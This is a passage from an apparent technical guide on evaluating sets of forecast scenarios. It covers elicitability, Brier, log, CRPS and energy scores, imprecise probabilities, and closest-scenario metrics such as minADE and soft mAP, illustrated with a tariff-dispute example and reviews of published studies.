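So far we have started with a score and worked out which answer it rewards. A tester may prefer to start with the target answer, such as "the smallest list with 90% coverage", and then look for a score that rewards it. Sometimes no such score exists. A target is elicitable if honest reporting does best in expectation under at least one score.

Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, study targets that can have several correct answers, such as "the most likely outcome" when two outcomes tie. A tester might ask for any one of the correct answers or for all of them. They prove that no target is elicitable in both ways, and some are elicitable in neither. The proof assumes that the correct answers in one situation can be some, but not all, of the correct answers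 in another, which is usually true.

A scoring rule can reward an adviser for naming a most likely outcome by giving a point if that outcome happens. But no rule can always reward naming every outcome tied for most likely. Suppose A and B each have a 40% probability. The complete answer is "A and B", so it must have a higher expected score than "A" alone. If a tiny amount of probability then moves from B to A, "A" alone becomes the correct answer and must have the higher expected score. But expected scores change smoothly with the probabilities, so a small enough shift can't reverse the lead that "A and B" had.

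Brehmer and Gneiting ask the same question about the shortest range with a given coverage, which seems a natural request. They find that it isn't elicitable for whole-number outcomes when any single-peaked distribution is possible, or for many kinds of continuous outcome. Some cases remain open, including mixtures of bell curves. The equal-tailed range is elicitable, and so is the range of a fixed width that is most likely to contain the outcome. Asking for this fixed-width range is the numerical counterpart of asking for exactly three scenarios.

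These results are about ranges of numbers, and the tariff outcomes have no natural order. But one of Brehmer and Gneiting's counterexamples can be adapted to lists. Consider three disputes in which A, B and C together have an 84% probability and none of them has less than 15%:

| | D | E | F | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Coverage of A, B, C, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dispute | 8% | 7% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
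| Second dispute | 8% | 5% | 3% | 92% | 89% |
| Third dispute | 8% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 92% | 90.5% |

No list of three scenarios reaches 90% in any of these disputes, so the smallest list that does has four. In the first dispute, both lists in the table are correct and must have equal expected scores. In the second, only the list with D is correct, so it must have a better expected score. Each probability in the third dispute is three quarters of its value in the first plus one quarter of its value in the second, and expected scores combine in the same proportions. The list with D must therefore have a better expected score in the third dispute too. But both lists are correct there, so their expected scores should be equal, and no score can meet all three requirements.

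A score also fails if the tester tries to remove the ambiguity by accepting only the most probable of the smallest lists, which *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions* (2022) treats as the standard choice. In the original tariff dispute, A to D has a coverage of exactly 90%. If a tiny amount of probability moves from D to F, that coverage drops below 90% and the correct list becomes A to E. The score would again have to reverse a definite lead because of an arbitrarily small change.

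An adviser with good probabilities can still follow the instruction "give the smallest list with 90% coverage", but the tester can't reward it for doing so one question at a time. The tester also can't check a list's coverage directly, because each question has only one outcome, and a hit doesn't show whether the list had a 90% or a 60% chance of including that outcome. Chzhen and colleagues note that methods meant to guarantee a fixed error rate on every question often fail to do so in practice.

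A better instruction for the importer's adviser would be "list every outcome you think has more than an 8% chance", scored with a list cost of 0.08. If the firm wants a 90% hit rate, it can ask for that rate across all its questions and compare advisers by average list length. Conformal prediction, which a later section explains, can achieve that rate. Coverage will still be higher on easy questions than on hard ones. If the firm needs the smallest 90% list for a particular question, it should ask for the probabilities, score those, and work out the list itself.

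## Scoring scenarios that carry probabilities

When an adviser attaches a probability to each scenario, the tester can score the set as a distribution, using a proper scoring rule. The Brier score from the first section works for named outcomes, provided the tester handles the residual correctly. For numbers and paths, the tester needs a score that also measures how far each scenario was from what happened.

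### Named outcomes and the residual

Suppose the adviser answers the tariff question with "A 40%, B 25%, C 15%, anything else 20%". The last number is the residual, the probability that none of the listed scenarios happens. If "anything else" is scored as a fourth outcome, which occurs if the dispute ends in D, E or F, the average Brier score is 0.715. An adviser that gives correct probabilities for all six outcomes averages 0.740, which is worse even though it told the firm more, because it also had to distinguish D, E and F.

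Shorter lists score even better. An adviser that lists only the import ban, at 4%, and puts 96% on "anything else" averages 0.077. One that lists nothing gets a perfect score of zero. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities for a given list of outcomes, but an adviser that draws up its own list can improve its score by leaving outcomes out.

Two other treatments of the residual solve this. The tester can leave the residual out of the sum and treat any unlisted outcome as if the adviser had given it 0%, which adds 1 to the score. Or, if the tester has a complete list of possible outcomes, it can split the residual evenly among those the adviser didn't mention. The table shows the average score for each answer, and lower scores are better.

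| Answer | Residual treated as an outcome | Residual left out | Residual split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing listed, residual 100% | 0 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| F 4%, residual 96% | 0.077 | 0.998 | 0.814 |
| A 40%, B 25%, C 15%, residual 20% | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.742 |
| All six outcomes | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Under both of these rules, the adviser does best by stating its true probabilities, and the fullest answer gets the best score. A small scoring mistake can undo this. If the tester counts unlisted outcomes as misses but still adds the square of the residual, an adviser that believes its three scenarios have probabilities of 40, 25 and 15%, with a residual of 20%, will score better by stating 45, 30 and 20%, with a residual of 5%.

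Leaving the residual out is more practical for open questions, where nobody can list every outcome. But like the list penalty, it doesn't stop advisers from being vague. The scenario "tensions continue in some form", given a probability of 90%, has an average score of 0.19. A tester who has fixed the six outcomes can divide that 90% equally among the five that the scenario covers, which raises the average to 0.83, about the same as for an adviser that knows nothing.

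The tester should also check the residual over many questions. When an adviser reserves 20% for "anything else", the actual outcome should be missing from its list about one time in five.

### When small probabilities matter

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that happened. It is also proper, and lower is again better. In the tariff dispute, the correct six probabilities have an average score of 1.53, using natural logarithms.

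The two scores differ most on unlikely outcomes. Suppose an adviser gives the import ban a 0.1% chance instead of the correct 4%, and adds the difference to A. Its average Brier score rises only from 0.740 to 0.743, while its average log score rises from 1.53 to 1.64. The mistake matters to the firm, which should buy its $300,000 stockpile if the chance of a ban is above 3%. The log score is therefore the better choice when the set is meant to warn of rare and costly events.

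The drawback of the logarithmic score is that it gives an infinite penalty when an outcome to which the adviser assigned 0% occurs. One such miss ruins the adviser's average over any number of questions. An adviser that lists A, B and C with probabilities adding up to 100% will eventually have such a miss, even though its Brier score would be only 0.03 worse on average than the best possible. The tester can prevent infinite penalties by dividing the residual probability among the unlisted outcomes and requiring every outcome to receive at least, say, 0.1%.

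### Quantities and the CRPS

A scenario about a quantity is hardly ever exactly right. If the adviser says that the dispute will cost the firm $9 million and the cost turns out to be $9.2 million, the Brier score would count a miss. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, gives credit for coming close. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Samples to Scenarios*, write it for a set of weighted scenarios:

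CRPS = Σ pₙ |xₙ − y| − ½ Σ Σ pₙ pₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

Here xₙ is the value in scenario n, pₙ is its probability and y is the outcome. The first term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, weighted by probability. The second is half the average distance between two scenarios drawn independently from the adviser's distribution. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the size of the forecast's error.

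Suppose the dispute will cost the firm either nothing, with a probability of 0.9, or $10 million, with a probability of 0.1. In millions of dollars, the possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Score if the cost is 0 | Score if the cost is 10 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at 90%, 10 at 10% | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| 0 only | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 10, equally weighted | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

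For the honest pair, the first term is 1 if the cost is 0 and 9 if it is 10, and the second term subtracts 0.9 in both cases. Without that subtraction, the honest pair would average 1.8 and score worse than the single forecast, so an adviser would never mention the $10 million loss. If the tester subtracted the whole average distance instead of half of it, the adviser would do best by exaggerating the chance of that loss to 30%.

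The equally weighted pair contains both possible outcomes, so its coverage is 100%, yet its expected loss is two and a half times that of a single forecast that ignores the $10 million. Unweighted scenarios can therefore be worse than one forecast if people read them as equally likely. The Bank of Canada gave no probabilities for its two tariff scenarios of April 2025, and a reader could easily have assumed that each had a 50% chance.

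The adviser can avoid this without perfect probabilities. If it gives the $10 million loss a probability q, the expected score is 0.9 + 10(q − 0.1)², so any q between 0 and 20% beats the single forecast. Equal weights would also beat it if the less likely outcome had a true probability above 25%.

The formula resembles the Brier score because the CRPS is built from Brier scores. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on scenarios for financial portfolios, describes the CRPS as the Brier score for the question "will the value be above this threshold?", added up over every possible threshold. In the example, the yes-or-no question is the same for every threshold between 0 and 10, so the total is ten times one Brier score. According to the same paper, honesty is the only best answer provided that the distributions have a finite average. The paper also relates the CRPS to the interval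 score in the previous section, which tests a distribution only at the two ends of a range, while the CRPS tests it everywhere.

### Paths and the energy score

Many scenarios describe a path, such as the firm's costs in each quarter. The energy score extends the CRPS to this case by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two paths. The choice of distance matters a good deal.

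Dai and colleagues add up the absolute differences over all the time steps. With this distance, the score equals the sum of the CRPS values for each step, so it isn't affected by whether the adviser has combined the steps correctly. Suppose the dispute will cost the firm either nothing in both halves of the year or $10 million in both, with equal probability. One adviser gives each of those two paths a 50% chance. Another gives a 50% chance each to "nothing, then $10 million" and "$10 million, then nothing". Both advisers score 5, even though the second is always wrong about the path.

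The usual energy score uses straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. It gives the first adviser 3.5 and the second 6.5. The difference matters to a firm that could survive one bad half-year but not two in a row. A tester who scores paths should put quantities with different units on a common scale, then use the straight-line version.

### Scenarios that cost nothing

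An adviser could add fifty scenarios with a probability of zero to its answer without changing its Brier score, log score or CRPS. Adding scenarios with very small probabilities barely changes the scores either. For example, a scenario that the adviser gives 0.1% and that never happens worsens the Brier score by one millionth of a point.

Duplicates aren't penalized either. If the adviser replaces a 90% scenario with three copies at 30% each, both terms of the CRPS stay the same. A proper score therefore discourages an adviser from giving its clutter too much probability but not from including it, so the reader still has to get through fifty scenarios to find the three that matter.

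The tester can fix this by adding a fixed penalty for each scenario listed. If the Brier score is computed without the residual, listing a scenario at its true probability p improves the expected score by p². With a penalty of 0.0064 per scenario, an adviser should list only scenarios above 8%, because 0.08² is 0.0064. In the tariff dispute, those are again A to D. The penalty doesn't depend on the stated probabilities, so the adviser still does best by stating them honestly.

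### A forecasting model that outputs weighted scenarios

Most AI models that forecast series of numbers express uncertainty by drawing equally weighted random samples. Dai and colleagues built TimePrism, a model that outputs scenarios together with their probabilities. It is deliberately simple. One layer produces 25 possible trends, another produces 25 seasonal patterns, and the model combines them into 625 scenarios. A third layer assigns the probabilities.

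For each training example, Dai and colleagues found the scenario closest to what happened, moved it closer and raised its probability. They did not train the model on the CRPS. Their method amounts to using a log score on which scenario will come closest. A numerical scenario almost never comes true exactly, so the most sensible meaning for its probability is the chance that it will come closest.

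They tested TimePrism on electricity use, exchange rates, solar power, road traffic and visits to Wikipedia, forecasting 24 hours or 30 days ahead. It had the best CRPS on four of the five and came second on Wikipedia. Its seven rivals included much larger neural networks. But Dai and colleagues also varied the number of scenarios on three of the datasets, and those results make it less clear why the model won:

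| CRPS (lower is better) | Electricity | Exchange rates | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival, 100 samples | 0.232 | 0.648 | 0.236 |
| TimePrism, 1 scenario | 0.409 | 0.596 | 0.199 |
| TimePrism, 16 scenarios | 0.414 | 0.611 | 0.137 |
| TimePrism, 625 scenarios | 0.133 | 0.468 | 0.085 |
| TimePrism, 1,024 scenarios | 0.139 | 0.452 | 0.082 |

With a single scenario, TimePrism beat every rival on exchange rates and solar power, so some of its advantage must come from a better basic forecast rather than from the weighted scenarios. On electricity and exchange rates, 16 weighted scenarios did no better than one. The large gains came with hundreds of scenarios, which a computer can use to schedule a power plant but which are too many for a board to discuss. The experiment supports attaching probabilities to scenarios in automated forecasting much more than in the short lists that an AI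 adviser would give to people.

### Fair scores for samples

Samples carry probabilities even though each has the same weight. If a model draws ten possible costs and nine of them are 0, it has in effect given 0 a probability of 90%. Meteorologists call such a set of samples an ensemble.

The ordinary CRPS penalizes small ensembles. Suppose a model draws M samples from the true distribution in the cost example. Its expected score is 0.90 + 0.90/M, so with nine samples it ties with the forecast "0", at 1.00, and with fewer it scores worse. This happens because the second term of the CRPS averages over M² pairs, and M of those pairs compare a sample with itself. Their distance is zero, which makes the ensemble look less spread out than the distribution it came from.

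The fair CRPS divides by M(M − 1) instead, which leaves out those pairs. The perfect model then has an expected score of 0.90 with any sample size of two or more. The fair score measures how good the model would be with unlimited samples, while the ordinary score measures how good this particular set is. Testers need the fair score to compare models that produce ensembles of different sizes. With 100 samples, the correction is about 1% for a well-calibrated model, so sample size doesn't explain TimePrism's lead over the other models.

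Testers should not use the fair score on scenarios that an adviser has picked by hand. Its correction assumes that the scenarios are random draws, and an adviser that chooses them can exploit this. Suppose the adviser offers two unweighted scenarios, a cost of 0 and a cost of $1 billion. If the true cost is anywhere between them, its average distance from the two scenarios is $500 million. The fair score then subtracts a second term, which is also $500 million, and the result is a perfect zero. For a short list with stated probabilities, the weighted CRPS is the right score without the correction.

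### AI weather ensembles

The best evidence that an AI system can learn to produce good sets of scenarios from such a score comes from weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI ensemble in regular service in July 2025. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. During training, the model makes several forecasts from the same starting conditions, each with different random noise, and learns to improve the group's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In tests of forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast lengths.

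The fair CRPS has another loophole. If every ensemble member but one is exactly right, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the score. Lang and colleagues closed this loophole by mixing in some of the ordinary CRPS, and they call the result "almost fair".

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a model called FGN on the CRPS at each location separately. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* reports that FGN outperformed earlier AI ensembles and forecast tropical cyclone tracks skillfully. The company released it as WeatherNext 2 in November 2025. Like the sum of absolute differences, this training score doesn't measure whether the model has combined the locations correctly. FGN still produced realistic weather patterns, probably because the same random noise affects the whole map at once. An adviser that writes its scenarios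 as text has no comparable constraint, so a tester can't assume that its scenarios will combine outcomes realistically.

Weather models also have decades of past weather to learn from, with a new outcome every few hours. Trade disputes and court rulings provide far fewer cases, so the success of these ensembles doesn't show that the same training would work for predicting them.

### Why ranges of probability are hard to score

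So far every scenario has had a single probability. Advisers sometimes prefer a range, such as "20 to 30%", because their evidence is thin or their sources disagree. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) propose prompts that get language models to express uncertainty this way. They argue that the usual methods fail in some settings, including ambiguous questions.

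Researchers call these ranges imprecise probabilities. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous single-number score is strictly proper for them, meaning that none always makes the true range the only best answer. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event shows why. An adviser that honestly states a probability p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which follows a curve through 0.1600 at 20%, 0.1875 at 25% and 0.2100 at 30%.

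Suppose the tester sets two penalties for the answer "20 to 30%", one for when the event happens and one for when it doesn't. The expected penalty is then a straight line in p. If the line meets the curve at 20% and 30%, its value at 25% is 0.1850, which is below the curve, so an adviser that is sure of 25% would score better by pretending to be unsure. The tester can raise the line until it only touches the curve at 25%, but then the range carries the same penalties as the plain answer "25%", and an adviser that really is unsure has no reason to say so.

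Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a related result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. If a scoring rule must score the true range of probabilities at least as well as any other answer, whichever probability in that range is correct, then it must give every answer the same score.

An adviser's probability ranges can be calibrated without being informative. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If an adviser says "20 to 30%" for each of a hundred events, between 20 and 30 of them should happen. An adviser that says "0 to 100%" for every event is sure to pass this test.

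### Accepting some tactical answers

In response to their own result, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane replaced the single-number score with a lexicographic one, which compares answers on one criterion and uses another only to break ties. This score is strictly proper when the answer is a range of probabilities for one event.

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, objects that many uses need an ordinary continuous score. A neural network, for example, can't learn without one. His own scores combine two kinds of error, bad advice and missed opportunities, which are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose a bet pays $1 if an event happens. An adviser that says "20 to 30%" recommends buying the bet for less than 20 cents or selling it for more than 30 cents, and gives no advice about prices in between. If the event happens, its advice to sell was wrong, and it also failed to recommend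 buying at 50 cents, which would have made money. A wider range leads to less bad advice but more missed opportunities, and "0 to 100%" gives no bad advice but misses every opportunity.

The tester decides how much weight to give each kind of error, and the adviser may respond by reporting a wider or narrower range than it believes. Konek thinks this is sometimes desirable. A score that encourages narrower ranges could help when an expert is so afraid of being wrong that their ranges are useless. Public health officials might instead want a score that makes experts more cautious than they naturally are. This argument is fair when the tester knows which way an adviser tends to err. The tester usually doesn't know this about a new AI adviser, and so can't tell whether the adviser reported its honest range or adjusted it to improve its score.

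In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues return to the problem using an ordinary proper score for single probabilities. They ask which answers the forecaster would consider acceptable, which depends on how it makes decisions. If it accepts any answer that is best under at least one probability it considers possible, the acceptable answers reproduce its set of probabilities exactly. If it chooses the answer with the best worst-case expected score, it accepts only one. Under the Brier score, that answer is the point in its range closest to 50%, so a forecaster that believes "20 to 30%" will say "30%" and the tester won't learn that its range extends down to 20%.

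### Scoring a range by the decision it leads to

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that nobody can evaluate a range of probabilities without knowing what it is for. In their method, the person advised takes the action whose highest expected loss over the range is smallest, and the score is the loss that follows. Suppose the adviser gives the import ban a probability of 2 to 8%. Without a stockpile, the importer's expected loss could be as high as $800,000 (8% of $10 million), so it spends $300,000 on the stockpile. If there is a ban, the score is $300,000 instead of $10 million.

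Under this score, no answer beats the true range, but some may equal it. For example, the importer would have bought the stockpile if the adviser had said only "8%". Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any fixed decision problem, a single probability does as well as the range in some cases.

Ranges become useful when an adviser doesn't know who will use its answer. For example, a second firm might be able to spend $250,000 on a domestic factory that would earn $10 million if the government banned imports. At the firm's worst-case probability of 2%, the factory's expected earnings are only $200,000, so the firm declines. No single probability would lead both firms to these cautious choices, because the importer buys only if the probability is above 3% and the second firm declines only if it is below 2.5%. Fröhlich and Williamson prove more generally that for every answer that differs from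 the true range, there is some decision for which the true range does better.

They also find that a good score and good calibration can conflict, which doesn't happen with single probabilities. They call an adviser calibrated if it could insure users against their losses, at prices based on its own forecasts, and break even in the long run. In some cases the forecast with the best score isn't calibrated because it understates the losses. A tester who accepts ranges may therefore have to choose between forecasts that lead to good decisions and forecasts that give trustworthy warnings.

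### Making the user's preferences part of the score

Planning for the worst case is only one way to use a range, and another user might take the average. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user tell the adviser beforehand how they will turn the range into a decision, and give the adviser a share of the user's gains. The true range is then always among the best answers, but it still isn't the only one, because an adviser that knows the user will plan for the worst case can do just as well by reporting only the worst end.

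Singh and colleagues solve this by choosing the method at random after the adviser has answered. The user might draw a weight between 0 and 1 and use it to pick a point between the two ends of the range. The adviser knows how the user will draw the weight, but not the result. Only the true range gives the answer that the adviser's beliefs imply under every possible weight. They prove that this randomized score is strictly proper. It avoids the 2012 result by using information about the user, which that result did not allow for.

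The proof assumes that the adviser judges its prospects using whichever weight the user draws. That may be true of a human expert who has agreed to the arrangement, but it is doubtful for an AI model trained on the scores it actually receives. Suppose the tester applies the Brier score to a point drawn at random from the adviser's range. The answer "25%" will score about 0.0008 better on average than "20 to 30%", whatever the true frequency of the event, because the random draw only adds error. Training would slowly teach the model to stop giving ranges. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

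The method also requires users to know their own preferences. For lists of answers, the relevant preference is α, which distinguishes u65 from u80, and *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) offers a way to find it. The user sees how two classifiers did on the same few cases and says which they prefer. For example, one classifier might always give a single answer and be right 80% of the time, while the other is right with a single answer 65% of the time and with a pair another 20%. A user who likes both equally values a correct pair at 0.75 of a correct single answer. Each reply cuts the range of possible values of α roughly in half. In the paper's experiments, each comparison needed at most 12 cases, but the users were simulated, so the results don't show how consistently real people would answer.

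The theory of scoring probability ranges is still much more developed than the practice. A tester who has to rank advisers today should ask for one probability per scenario and score that. Advisers can also give ranges, and the tester can check these for calibration as long as it also reports their average width.

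## Scoring by the closest scenario

A closest-scenario score uses only the scenario that came nearest to what happened, whereas the CRPS and the energy score use every scenario in a set. Researchers use closest-scenario scores to test software that predicts the paths of road users, which a self-driving car needs to plan its own path. For each car, cyclist or pedestrian (an "agent"), the software gives several possible paths over the next few seconds. *The WayHome* (2023) notes that the contests run by the robotaxi company Waymo and by Argoverse, a driving-data project, allow six paths per agent.

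The score ignores the other five because a car takes only one path. A right turn doesn't show that "it may turn left" was a bad prediction. However, the score also ignores probabilities, which is a drawback. In the earlier example of a dispute that will cost the firm either nothing or $10 million, an adviser that lists both amounts gets a perfect score of zero, even if it gives the wrong amount a 99% chance.

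### The four standard scores

Two of the standard scores measure distance. The minimum average displacement error, or minADE, is the average distance between the agent and the best path over all time steps. The minimum final displacement error, or minFDE, considers only where the paths end:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₖ(t) − y(t)‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖xₖ(T) − y(T)‖

Here xₖ(t) is the agent's position at time t according to path k, y(t) is its actual position, T is the last time step and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The tester averages the result over all agents, and lower scores are better. *Recover to Predict* (2026) defines the scores this way. *LANet* (2025) describes a variant for the Argoverse 2 dataset, in which minADE is calculated from the path that ends closest to the agent's actual final position, even if another path was closer on average.

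The other two scores use a window around the agent's actual endpoint. A path that ends inside the window is a hit, and the miss rate is the share of agents for which none of the six paths hits:

miss rate = agents without a hit / all agents

Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a radius of 2 meters. Waymo uses a rectangle, because driving in the wrong lane is a different mistake from driving at the wrong speed. Eight seconds ahead, a path for a fast-moving agent may be off by 6 meters along the direction of travel but only 3 meters to the side. These limits are half as large for the slowest agents. In the tariff dispute, the miss rate is 100% minus coverage, so the list "A, B or C" has a miss rate of 20%.

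Papers calculate miss rate in different ways, so readers should check which formula a paper uses. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, a 2025 survey by Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, defines it as the share of all predicted positions that fall outside the threshold. A set with one perfect path and five distant ones has a miss rate of 83% under that formula, but zero in the contests.

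Soft mAP, Waymo's main score, also uses the model's confidence in each path. The tester sorts the paths for all agents from most to least confident and works down the list. At each step, precision is the share of paths so far that were hits, and recall is the share of agents that those paths have hit. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision. Waymo calculates it separately for eight shapes of path, such as straight, left and left U-turn, and takes the mean:

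mAP = (1/8) Σ (average precision for each shape)

Rare maneuvers therefore count as much as driving straight ahead. If two paths land in the same window, plain mAP counts the less confident one as a false alarm, while soft mAP leaves it out. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

### How the distance score drops rare outcomes

To get the best expected distance score, a model has to place its k scenarios so that the outcome will be as close as possible, on average, to the nearest one. Engineers call this problem quantization, which means representing many possible values by a few. With squared distance, the model minimizes

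expected loss = E[minₖ (xₖ − y)²]

where E is the average over everything that could happen. Each scenario stands for the outcomes that are closer to it than to any other scenario. Its best position is the average of those outcomes, as Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024) explain in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*.

Suppose outcomes fall into two bell-shaped clusters, a main one centered on 0 and a far one centered on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The adviser has two scenarios. If it puts one in the middle of each cluster, the expected loss is 1. If it puts both in the main cluster, at about −0.8 and 0.8, the expected loss falls to 0.36 for outcomes in that cluster but rises to about 86 for outcomes in the far one.

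| Probability of the far cluster | Loss with one scenario in each cluster | Loss with both in the main cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 8.9 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The adviser does best by dropping the far cluster if its probability is below about 0.75%. This threshold falls as the far cluster gets farther away. If the cluster were centered on 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be only 1 in 15,000. The threshold also falls as the list gets longer, because a sixth scenario in the main cluster adds very little. With six scenarios and the far cluster at 10, the threshold is about 1 in 3,000.

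A list cost, by contrast, drops outcomes based only on their probability. Neither rule automatically accounts for how much harm an outcome would do, but the distance score can if the tester chooses a unit that reflects harm. A firm that measures distance in tariff points will get scenarios that are far apart in tariff points. If it measures distance in dollars of cost instead, an outcome that would ruin it is far from the others and is likely to get its own scenario.

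### Why distance and window scores disagree

minFDE uses plain distance, which punishes a big miss less than squared distance does. With plain distance, the adviser should drop the far cluster at any probability below about 3.7%. Suppose the probability is 2%, and compare three scores, all of which are better when lower:

| Score | One scenario in each cluster | Both in the main cluster |
|---|---|---|
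| Average distance | 0.80 | **0.65** |
| Average squared distance | **1.00** | 2.1 |
| Miss rate, window of 3 on either side | **0.3%** | 2.0% |

A single scenario at 0 already covers nearly everything in the main cluster, so a second one there adds almost nothing under the miss rate. Under plain distance the second one helps, because it brings the nearest scenario closer on most questions. Distance scores therefore tend to reward crowding around the likely outcome, while window scores tend to reward spread. This difference depends on the width of the window. With a window of only 2 on either side, one scenario per cluster misses 4.6% of the time, and crowding scores better, as it does under distance.

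Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, measured the conflict on Waymo's data. They trained one model to predict a distribution and then picked six paths from it in two ways, using a method that a later section describes:

| Paths chosen for | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window scores | 0.50 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
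| Distance scores | 0.16 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

The paper compares two sets of paths from the same model with 12 other results. One set ranked first on soft mAP and last on minFDE, and the other ranked last on soft mAP and first on minFDE, although both drew on the same information about the traffic. Other teams build a preference for one metric into their systems. Those competing on Waymo's data often generate 64 paths and delete any that end too close to one with higher confidence, which improves soft mAP and usually worsens minFDE.

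The window score is usually the better choice for an AI adviser, because a firm either prepares for a quota or doesn't. A distance score makes more sense for a quantity such as next year's shipping costs, where every dollar of error matters.

### Why longer lists always score better

Adding a scenario can't increase the distance between the outcome and the closest scenario. An adviser that knows nothing about tariffs can list twenty rates, from 1.25% to 48.75% in steps of 2.5 points, and one of them will be within 1.25 points of any tariff up to 50%. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's dataset, tested one model with increasing numbers of predicted paths. The model's minADE kept improving, while its mAP peaked at three paths for 3-second and 5-second forecasts and at six paths for 8-second forecasts.

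Published studies use lists of different lengths. Finet and colleagues give 3, 5, 10 and 20 as typical for pedestrians, and they warn that the best models often differ by only a few centimeters. Scores from lists of different lengths shouldn't be compared. A fixed limit solves that problem, but a model can still fill five of its six places with poor paths without hurting its score, as long as the sixth is good. Researchers have tried three other fixes.

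One option is to add a penalty for low confidence. Argoverse 2's main score, brier-minFDE, is minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave to the best path. This resembles the Brier score but leaves out the probabilities of the other paths. With three or more paths it isn't proper, meaning that a model can improve its expected score by misstating its probabilities. Suppose three paths have chances of 50, 30 and 20% of being the closest. Stating those numbers gives an average penalty of 0.400, while stating 61, 36 and 3% gives 0.387. A tester can fix this by using the full Brier score for the question "which scenario will come closest?" The penalty also never exceeds 1, so its weight in the total depends on the unit of the error. It matters a lot next to an error of 1 meter and hardly at all next to an error of $200,000.

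Another fix is to measure precision alongside recall, as mAP does, so that confident mistakes lower the score. But padding the list with very unlikely scenarios still doesn't lower it. A scenario given less confidence than all the others goes to the bottom of the sorted list, where it can add hits without affecting the curve above it.

The third is to report a curve over k instead of a single number, which Finet and colleagues recommend because it shows how many scenarios are useful. They also describe a way to summarize the curve, which is to average the distance from the outcome to the nearest scenario over random subsets of every size. Suppose one adviser's three scenarios are 1, 2 and 3 points from the outcome, and another's are 1, 5 and 9 points from it. Both have the same minimum, but the first averages 1.4 and the second 2.8. This penalizes useless scenarios, but it penalizes sensible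 alternatives that didn't happen just as much, so it favors scenarios that are close together. It would be better to ask an adviser for its scenarios in order of importance, and then to score the first one, the first two, and so on.

None of these scores reliably detects near-copies. *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) points out that minADE and minFDE don't penalize a model for repeating one good path, and adds a separate measure of the distance between the two most similar paths.

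### Scenarios drawn at random

When a model draws its scenarios at random from a distribution instead of choosing them, a closest-scenario score rewards it for distorting that distribution. Suppose one outcome has a 90% probability and another has 10%, and the model makes six independent draws. If it draws with the true probabilities, its set will miss the actual outcome 5.3% of the time. If it draws with probabilities of 61% and 39%, the best split for six draws, its set will miss only 0.8% of the time. With sixteen draws, the best split is 54% and 46%. Song and Lee (2026), in *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?*, trained small models in this way to predict what a camera would see next, and the models' probabilities became more even, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

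The same thing happens with a continuous quantity. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, show that with many draws the best-scoring distribution is roughly the square root of the true one, rescaled to add up to 100%. For a bell curve, this makes the forecast about 41% too wide. Their proof covers only one dimension, but they found the same pattern in a model of highway traffic, where squaring the predicted distribution gave the best fit to where vehicles went.

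With many uncertain quantities at once, the score instead favors forecasts that are too narrow. Song and Lee calculate that the best-scoring spread for sixteen draws of 100 independent quantities is about 18% of the true spread. Random draws seldom come close on all 100, so staying near the average is safer. A tester therefore can't correct for the distortion by assuming that forecasts are always too wide. Thiede and Brahma recommend also reporting the log likelihood, which is the log score with its sign reversed.

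Good closest-scenario scores may not lead to good driving either. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) describes a variant of the displacement errors that correlates better with how well a car drives using the predictions.

### Winner-takes-all training

Developers also use the closest scenario to train models. In winner-takes-all training, the model produces several scenarios for a past case, the developer's program finds the one closest to what happened, and it adjusts the model to bring only that scenario closer to the outcome. Over many cases, the scenarios specialize in different kinds of outcome. If training goes well, it solves the quantization problem, and each scenario ends up at the average of the outcomes it represents. TimePrism, from the previous section, was trained this way.

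Training can also get stuck. In the two-cluster example, suppose the scenarios start at 2 and 50. Practically every outcome is closer to 2, so training never moves the second scenario. The first moves to the overall average, which is 1 if the far cluster has a 10% probability. The expected loss is then 10, when it could have been 1.

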